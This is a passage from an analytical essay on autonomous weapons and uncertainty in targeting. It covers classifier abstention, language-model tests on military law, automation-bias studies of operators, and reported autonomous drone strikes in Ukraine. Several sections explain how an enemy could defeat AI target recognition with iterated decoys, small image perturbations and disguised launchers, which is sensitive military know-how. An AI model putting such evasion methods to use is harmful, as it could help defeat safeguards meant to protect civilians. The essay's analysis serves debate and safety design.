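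Some models refused certain scenarios altogether, depending on the subject. The three closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused one set in the former Soviet Union. A weapon's designers could not count such refusals as abstention, because they were not caused by doubt about the target. Asking models to write out their reasoning first raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Three of the nine models also judged the answers, which is a weakness, though they used checklists written by experts in military law.

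*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026), presented in May, tested 21 commercial models with 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and reported "critical gaps". Companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date as a measure of the best systems.

### What carries over to combat

The mechanism behind the bird result applies to any classifier that must choose among known labels, including one used to find launchers, but the rates carry over less well. The munition's task is easier in one respect, because an unknown object is in danger only if it is labelled "launcher". If the accepted unknown birds had been spread evenly over the 100 species, each label would have gone to only 0.16 per cent of all unknown birds. Drilling rigs and lorries full of pipes would face a much higher risk than that, because they are far more likely to be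 mistaken for launchers than for cars.

An enemy can build decoys and keep the ones that fool the weapon, whereas the birds did not evolve to fool DINOv2. If each new design had a 16.3 per cent chance of acceptance, independent of the others, an enemy who tried ten against a captured munition would have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed. With EGUR-A's 11.6 per cent, the chance would still be 71 per cent. The enemy could then make hundreds of copies of a successful design. Tamang and colleagues note that small changes to an image can also mislead advanced classifiers. Disguising a real launcher so that the weapon holds back may be even easier.

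Conformal prediction is the method most weakened when an enemy changes its vehicles in response to the weapon, because the new objects then differ from the calibration pictures. A second sensor of a different kind is a better defence, since a decoy must then fool both. This works only if the software treats disagreement between the sensors as a reason to stop, which is the task the language models did worst.

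The tests of language models are weak evidence of how a munition would perform in its final minutes, because they used text and gave most models plenty of time. They are more relevant to the staff work before a strike. AgentAbstain and WARBENCH used very different tasks, and in both, conflicting sources caused more trouble than missing information. This agreement makes the weakness more credible than either result alone. Even if the software used for the Minab strike could have read the analyst's note as well as the targeting database, a model that picks one source and ignores the other might still have recommended the school as a target.

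Testing a weapon for combat would require people who try to defeat it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon accepts fewer than one unfamiliar object in 100, testers would need to present about 300 such objects and have it accept none. The objects would all have to be different, because 300 photographs of one decoy would mostly repeat the same result.

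## Tests of people who are asked to decide instead

A munition that detects its own uncertainty can send its images to an operator. This helps only if the operator has better information than the weapon, has enough time to use it, and is willing to disagree with the weapon's assessment.

Asking also helps only if the operator is right fairly often. In the worked model, a false engagement has a loss of 100 and a missed one a loss of 10, so flying past a truck with a 0.8 probability of being a launcher has an expected loss of 8. If the operator's answer is final, and the operator errs equally often on launchers and ordinary trucks, asking has an expected loss of 28 times the error rate (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28). Asking is therefore better than flying on only if the operator is right more than 71 per cent of the time, even if no loss is assigned to the operator's time.

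### Better information

People tend to find the same cases hard as the machine does. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI model had been too uncertain to label any of these photographs. Without any information about the model, participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time. The volunteers who originally labelled such photographs, including easy ones, were individually right about 96 per cent of the time. The people and photographs differed, so the comparison is rough, but an operator's average accuracy is clearly a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a machine would refer.

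Participants were right on 66 per cent of the photographs where the model's best guess was correct, and on 51 per cent where it was wrong. They therefore did about as well as chance on the photographs where their help was most needed. An operator who sees only the munition's own picture of a tarpaulin may do no better, and needs another source, such as a patrol's report.

### Willingness to disagree

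Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds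 regardless of the correct answer.

The researchers wanted people to take the task seriously, so they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that people would not treat never firing as a safe choice.

In the first experiment, with 135 participants recruited at a university, people reversed their judgement in 58.3 per cent of the rounds where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. In the truck example, that drop in accuracy would raise the expected loss of asking a person from 7.8, slightly less than the loss from flying on, to 12.9.

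Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, with 423 adults online, produced a larger effect. People reversed 67.3 per cent of their judgements when the machine disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They changed their minds almost as often when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box (65.1 per cent) as when a humanoid spoke to them (67.9 per cent), so a less lifelike design would not solve the problem. In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

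The task's difficulty favoured the robot, because participants had to identify a symbol from memory and never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. Those who switched their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not switch. It is reasonable for someone who is doing little more than guessing to defer to a partner who seems competent, but the participants were wrong to assume the robot was competent without evidence.

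### Cadets and the public

Soldiers may do better, especially if they can check the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

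The main comparison covers the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice, which was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

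Both measures need care because the percentages include rounds where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Estimates based only on rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences between the groups, are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The aversion figures probably overstate distrust. The study describes them as covering rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the cadet, but it counts 516 rounds, which is nearly every easy round with an algorithm. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included an algorithm, which gives about 524. The study therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who had already given the right answer would count as averse for not switching, despite having no reason to switch.

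| Group | What they judged | Could they check? | How often they switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 university participants | A symbol seen briefly | No | 58.3% of disagreements |
| 423 adults online | A symbol seen briefly | No | 67.3% of disagreements |
| 236 West Point cadets | The shape of an aircraft | Yes | 8.3% of rounds with wrong advice |
| 702 members of the public | The shape of an aircraft | Yes | 18.2% of rounds with wrong advice |

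The gap between the studies is smaller than it looks, because wrong advice contradicts only people who were right to begin with. In untimed practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and members of the public 52 per cent. If those rates held in the test itself, about 11 per cent of cadets and 35 per cent of the public would have changed their minds when wrong advice contradicted them. Both rates are still well below Holbrook's figures, plausibly because these participants could check the answer.

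Both studies found that people sometimes abandon a correct judgement because of a machine, and that the adviser's form matters little. Cadets responded about equally to algorithms and human analysts, but changed their judgement nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that an overstated test report could mislead a well-trained operator.

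Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted automation bias once the researchers accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and none was in combat.

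Some kinds of advice can sway cadets. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then asked them to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 changed their answer. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. These changes are not necessarily errors, because the question has no agreed right answer and no comparison group answered it repeatedly without advice. But an operator whose view depends on a machine's latest recommendation is a weak check on that machine.

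### Enough time

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice in about 7 per cent of cases. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the experts' reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier experiments also found more reliance under time pressure, while others found less.

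As on Vincennes, extra time also helps little without new evidence. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to study the final photograph, but it no longer showed the symbol. In the easier rounds, the cadets could see the features they needed, though they had only seconds to look. A munition with twenty minutes of fuel should therefore use some of that time to get the operator another view before asking for a decision.

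### Certifying the weapon in advance

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that human control in the last seconds is very meaningful. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings points out that even an attentive person needs about half a second to react, and that stress and time pressure lead people to overlook relevant information. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the shootdown.

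Cummings would focus on certification before launch, at two levels. Commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers and the military would prove that the weapon identifies such targets, and responds to unexpected events, significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever passed, Cummings thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

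On this view, a Tomahawk missile already qualifies against fixed, well-mapped targets, and the important human decision is whether to approve the target. The Minab strike shows how much depends on that approval. Cummings gives a similar case from 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and a review had missed the error.

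Moving targets are harder. Cummings wrote in 2019 that machine vision did not meet the standard and that engineers did not know how to predict its mistakes in unforeseen conditions. Image recognition has since improved, but a certificate still covers only the conditions testers thought to include. Cummings's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* calls for physical test ranges because testing only in simulation could miss catastrophic faults. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) would bar generative AI from controlling weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs.

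Certifying the weapon is probably the better safeguard when a person would have only seconds to intervene. It is a poor substitute for asking an operator about a parked truck, because the operator has minutes to decide and may have access to a patrol's report. A certificate could specify where the weapon may act alone and require it to ask an operator or hold fire elsewhere. Testers would have to assess the operator and the weapon together on the cases the weapon refers, because people's accuracy changes when a machine advises them.

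### A soldier's case for human judgement

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision he made twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and the machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

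Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have helped, but wants such a system only to inform a lethal decision and a person to make it. Ramos says autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes, while soldiers use context and behaviour to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

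The incident is awkward evidence for this position because human judgement failed. Most safeguards in this field would have failed too. All the reports agreed, so a weapon designed to refer decisions to a human only when its confidence is low would not have referred this one. A warning about contradictions would have helped only if another source, such as the positions of friendly troops, had contradicted the reports.

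Ramos's argument is stronger as a case for local knowledge. A platoon leader who has spent the night on the ridge knows things that no camera recorded. A remote operator with a picture and ten seconds to decide lacks that knowledge, so the argument gives little support to referring decisions to a person who is in charge in name only. Ramos also told the commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility had been his own. Cummings's certification would spread that responsibility among commanders, testers and manufacturers, who might each blame the others.

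Cummings and Ramos agree that machines are unready for chaotic ground combat, but Cummings treats readiness as something to determine by testing, while Ramos thinks machines are structurally incapable of such combat. One soldier's experience cannot settle this disagreement. Experienced soldiers and machines could judge the same recorded scenes, with known outcomes, to show whether soldiers infer intent better and in which situations.

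### Designing the question

An operator should record a judgement before seeing the software's label. This is not enough by itself, because Holbrook's participants did so and still switched most of the time, but the record lets the system detect a switch and respond to it. If an operator changes an answer from "ordinary truck" to "launcher" after seeing the label, the munition could hold fire unless the operator names a feature that justifies the change. Some correct changes of mind would then lead to missed engagements. Holbrook and colleagues suggest enforcing a period of deliberation, or showing the advice only if the person asks for it.

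When a model's confidence is low, it may be best not to show people its guess. In Bondi and colleagues' test with animal photographs, people were most accurate, at 61.9 per cent, when told only that the model had deferred. Showing people its guess lowered their accuracy on average, mainly because wrong guesses misled them more than correct ones helped.

However, a message that says only that the AI is deferring can also mislead people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. The AI showed its prediction for some causes, and for others it showed only a message that it deferred to the clinician.

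| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong AI advice | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, though they also differed from the others in other ways.

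If a munition labels the truck but not the low shape beside it, the operator could make the same mistake and conclude that nobody is there. The message should include the reason for doubt and what would resolve it, for example "Unidentified object, one metre high, two metres from the truck. May be a person. No heat reading yet." It should present the evidence for and against an attack together, since Tossell's cadets responded so strongly to whichever recommendation came last. None of these experiments tested a message that included a reason, so designers would have to try it on operators first.

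The number of referrals needs a limit. Bondi and colleagues capped theirs at 1 per cent of photographs. If one operator supervises ten munitions that each pass 60 vehicles an hour, a 1 per cent referral rate produces a question every ten minutes, while a 20 per cent rate produces one every 30 seconds, too often for careful checking. Once the limit is reached, the munition should abstain from further doubtful targets rather than decide them alone. An enemy could use decoys to fill the operator's queue, so the most urgent or valuable cases should go first. Very rare questions also carry a risk, because research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people who work with consistently accurate automation are more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

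Designers also have to choose what the system does if nobody answers. Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact with its operators. For a weapon, as with Patriot, the right default depends on the threat. The default also affects operators who do receive the question. Kahn and colleagues note that people consistently blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If the munition will attack unless someone objects, an unsure operator can let it kill by doing nothing. When it needs approval to attack, the easy mistake is a missed engagement, which in the truck example is a tenth as bad as a wrongful attack.

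## Drones in Ukraine that choose targets without a radio link

An operator can answer a weapon's request for a decision only while in contact with it, and in Ukraine both armies jam the links between drones and their operators. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that the usual result was a remote-controlled drone crashing in the countryside without hitting anything. Some drones could already steer themselves over the last 100 to 1,000 metres to the target, but of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. According to Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, such guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

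Most of these drones still attack what a person has chosen. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes a function called target lock. The operator marks an object on the drone's camera picture, and if jamming cuts the link, the software keeps the drone on course for that object. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that one model, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour that takes 18 seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack if the link has failed.

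Losing contact matters far more if nobody has picked a target yet. The drone cannot send pictures back, so it cannot defer to an operator, and it cannot be recalled. It can still leave an object alone, look again, or end its mission under a rule loaded before launch.

Russia has accepted this loss of control in at least some of its drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the change to jamming, loss of satellite navigation and heavy equipment losses. Ukrainian specialists who examined a captured Russian V2U drone found none of the parts an operator would need to control it. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

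A drone that sends no radio signals is also harder to detect. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned in early July that drone detectors no longer save people, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

Links can fail without any jamming. In his opinion column *"Скайнет" по-українськи*, Roman Yanenko recounts that on 14 October 2026 Ukrainian forces found that their American satellite terminals lost the connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, which ruined missions by fast interceptor drones. The limit was gone within ten days. Yanenko argues that Ukraine may hand lethal decisions to machines because it can no longer trust its communications.

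### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 kilometres from the front. The regional governor first reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three, and The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

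The New York Times investigated the strike with the help of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the people who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings. Before launch, operators programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station. It approached in a group of about six. Near the station, its software used the camera picture to select a final target, probably the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to clear a neighbouring building, hit the wall and exploded before reaching its target.

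Some of this account rests on objects that reporters saw, and some on what experts made of them.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was steering the drones by radio | Investigators found cameras but no antennas, and the group sent no signals | Strong |
| Such drones carried a computer that could process images | Reporters photographed one in each of two unexploded drones, and its maker, Nvidia, confirmed what it was | Strong for those two drones |
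| The software could recognise propane tanks | Ukrainian experts read unencrypted code | Depends on those experts |
| The drone that killed three people chose the tanks itself | The experts combined the code with the drone's destination | An inference |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its target, because it could have been following a programmed route. The camera, the computer and the stored pictures of the terrain fit that explanation too, since a drone can compare them with the ground below to stay on course. The collision with the wall fits both explanations. Only the code, which reportedly covers the types of object to attack, distinguishes them. Accounts differ on where the code came from. Meduza places the computer in the drone that struck the city, while The Insider mentions computers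 found in other drones. The reconstruction is probably right, but the public evidence that the drone chose its target is the word of Ukrainian specialists.

Bondar said that, if the findings hold up, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That seems to conflict with Bondar's April report, which says that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Perhaps nobody had linked those earlier casualties to a particular drone and its software.

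### A target that people chose

If the reconstruction is right, the software identified its target correctly. With a perfect classifier, the drone would have flown into the propane tanks while drivers stood nearby. The error, or the crime, was sending it to a city petrol station in the middle of the day.

Other strikes have also hit petrol stations. Komersant's *Russia attacked five gas stations in the Dnipropetrovsk region overnight* describes attacks less than a week earlier. ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026) reports that another strike in August killed an emergency worker, his young son and a third person. A petrol station can be a military objective if it supplies an army, but in case of doubt the law presumes that it is not one.

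No abstention rule would have corrected this, because such a rule stops an attack when an object may not match the target profile, and here the problem was the profile itself. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Ukrainian drone that takes over for the last 500 metres, told NPR that "it's the human that decides how to use that tool." His statement describes this strike fairly but doesn't cover what a drone does after launch.

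A separate detector for people might have helped, but commanders who send drones to petrol stations have little reason to install one. The fallback state also mattered, because the drone missed its target and exploded anyway. If the warhead had stayed unarmed until the drone had a clear path to its target, the collision might not have killed anyone.

### The Ukrainian test

A month before the strike, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a similar use of drones by Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, gave the account at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in Britain.

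Kokhanovskyy described a single test carried out about two years earlier. A Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar programmed ten small drones to fly three to five kilometres to the front, which took around ten minutes. There they switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and began to search for targets. Nobody could see their video or contact them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The unit then sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

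This evidence that machines have killed people without a human decision is thin, though Tom's Hardware calls it the most compelling so far. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes that no recording shows the attacks and that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test. According to *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian news article, the drones were not his company's, and the unit credited them with the deaths because the scene resembled other places where ordinary Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers. But ordinary drones were common on that stretch of the front and could have killed these soldiers too, leaving a similar scene.

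Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which prefaces its assessment with "If true", reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting. But a supplier gains little by inventing a test that his own government's rules forbid. The test probably took place, though it is less certain that it killed anyone.

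### No match, or several

A weapon that chooses its own target needs a rule for what to do when nothing matches its target profile, and another for when several things do. Without a radio link, nobody can decide for it during the flight. The published accounts contain very little about either rule.

| Weapon | One match | No match | Several matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia | Attack it, according to Ukrainian experts | Not reported | Not reported |
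| Ukrainian drones in the 2024 test | Attack it | Not reported | Attack "everything", with no order or division of targets reported |
| Drones with target lock | Follow the object the operator marked | Not reported, if the camera loses the object | The operator has already chosen |
| Drones that lost their signal in Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airbases | The warhead activates | Not reported | Not reported |

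The last row comes from UNIAN, which relays Ukraine's statement that these drones continued along a planned route and that their warheads activated when the drones detected targets. This might mean that a drone that detected nothing stayed unarmed, or only that the warheads exploded on reaching a target.

The other cases offer at most weak evidence of what a drone does when it finds no match. Some of the Molniyas came down without exploding and stayed largely intact. A faulty fuse could explain that, but so could a rule that disarms a drone when it finds no match, and the wreckage would look the same from the outside. In the 2024 test, ten drones killed about two soldiers and hit a truck. The other drones may have attacked the same targets, hit something nobody noticed, or run out of battery while searching.

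The missing rules could matter more to bystanders than the classifier's accuracy. A drone that finds no propane tank might dive on the middle of the petrol station, whatever is there, or fly on and search the next street, which nobody chose as a target area. If it sees several tanks and picks the one that best matches its training images, a family may be parked beside that tank. Six drones with the same software may all choose the same tank.

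### Wasted drones and manufactured doubt

Small attack drones fly one way because saving enough battery to return would halve how far they can search from the launch point. Once a drone has flown more than half its maximum range, it will be lost whether or not it attacks, so holding fire looks wasteful.

The worked model does not support that conclusion. If the drone is lost whether or not it attacks, its price adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and leaves the engagement threshold unchanged. Holding fire then gives up only the chance of hitting a real target, which M already includes. If the drone can land and fly again, its price is a reason to abstain.

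A better argument for firing on weak evidence is that F can be small at the front, where civilians have left and friendly troops are somewhere else. A false engagement there usually wastes a drone on a decoy or a wreck. With F at 1 and M at 10, the threshold is 0.091, compared with 0.909 over a city, where F is back at 100. Zaporizhzhia is close enough to the front that a drone set to the lower threshold could easily end up over the city.

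*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, warns that an adversary can use camouflage, deception and jamming to distort what an AI system observes. Suppose 20 launchers and 80 farm trucks use a road, and all the trucks have tarpaulins. An enemy who learns that the munition leaves covered vehicles alone will cover all 20 launchers. With F at 100 and M at 10, leaving every covered vehicle alone loses 200 units, while attacking them all loses 8,000. The munition should therefore still hold fire, even though the tarpaulins protect every launcher. Attacking all the vehicles would be better only if F were below 2.5.

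A disguised launcher still has to uncover its tubes before it can fire. A loitering munition may be able to wait for that moment, but a small drone with a few minutes of battery usually cannot.

An enemy can also exploit drones that attack on weak evidence. If there are three decoys for every launcher, these drones will make an average of four attacks for each launcher they hit. Decoys beside houses would draw attacks that endanger the people inside.

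A drone that loses its link should be allowed to finish an attack on an object that a person has already chosen, but not to start one of its own. This would meet much of the military need, since jamming often cuts the link close to the target. Making drones hold fire whenever they lose contact would keep every jammed area safe from them, which is the problem both armies adopted onboard guidance to solve.

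### Limits that a tarpaulin cannot defeat

For drones that choose their own targets, the Geneva text proposes limits on target types, area and duration. Areej also wants clear limits on where and when weapons that keep learning during use may operate, and reliable ways to deactivate them.

Target types should be narrow, and they also have to be things that civilians do not use. "Propane tank" is a narrow type, but civilians use propane tanks. An active air-defence radar meets both requirements. It is also hard for an enemy to disguise such a target without losing the use of it, because a crew that switches off its radar to hide can no longer operate it.

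Like a timer, a limit on area works even if the software recognises nothing correctly. If the Molniyas had been able to attack only within five kilometres of the front, no mistake about tanks or tarpaulins would have brought an armed one to Zaporizhzhia, as long as its navigation worked. The enemy can respond by parking launchers in the nearest town beyond the limit, where the drones will not attack them. A limit on area also does not protect everyone inside it. Under the rule "everything it sees", the 2024 drones would presumably also have attacked soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects.

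A time limit costs small drones little, because they fly for only minutes anyway.

Designers could also reverse the default, so that the warhead stays unarmed unless the drone has a recognised target within its permitted area and time. A drone that found no target would then fall without exploding. Falling debris can still hurt people, though far less often than a warhead. Armies have a reason to dislike this default, because the enemy can study whatever comes down intact. Ukrainian experts learned what they know about the Molniya's software from a computer that survived. The data on that computer was not encrypted, and encryption could protect such data without the drone having to explode above a street.

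### The British debate

Russia's example has strengthened the case elsewhere for no longer requiring humans to choose targets. Maksym Savanevskyi, a spokesman for Azhnyuk's company, which sells autonomous drones, argues in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) that their development can no longer be stopped. British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

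The official may be right about the adversaries, but that doesn't show what Britain would gain by copying them. Target lock already lets a drone finish an attack when its link is jammed. Letting the drone choose its own target helps most when no operator can see the target before the link fails, for example far behind the front, or when too many drones are arriving for people to assign each one. Britain could relax the rule for those cases only.

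Ukrainian officials said in June that AI may not make the final decision to attack a person, though Ukraine has more reason than Britain to let weapons choose targets without a human. According to *Potrjeno*, their reason is that human pilots greatly reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians. That position may not last, since Kokhanovskyy says the government is discussing looser rules with manufacturers, and Meduza reports that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

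*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, adds the objection that the British Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without records, the ministry could not tell whether a looser rule was killing more civilians. Drones without a link would make the records harder to keep because they send back no pictures. Someone would have to fly another drone over the area after each attack, as the Ukrainian unit did in 2024, and even that unit could not be sure which weapon had killed the people it found.
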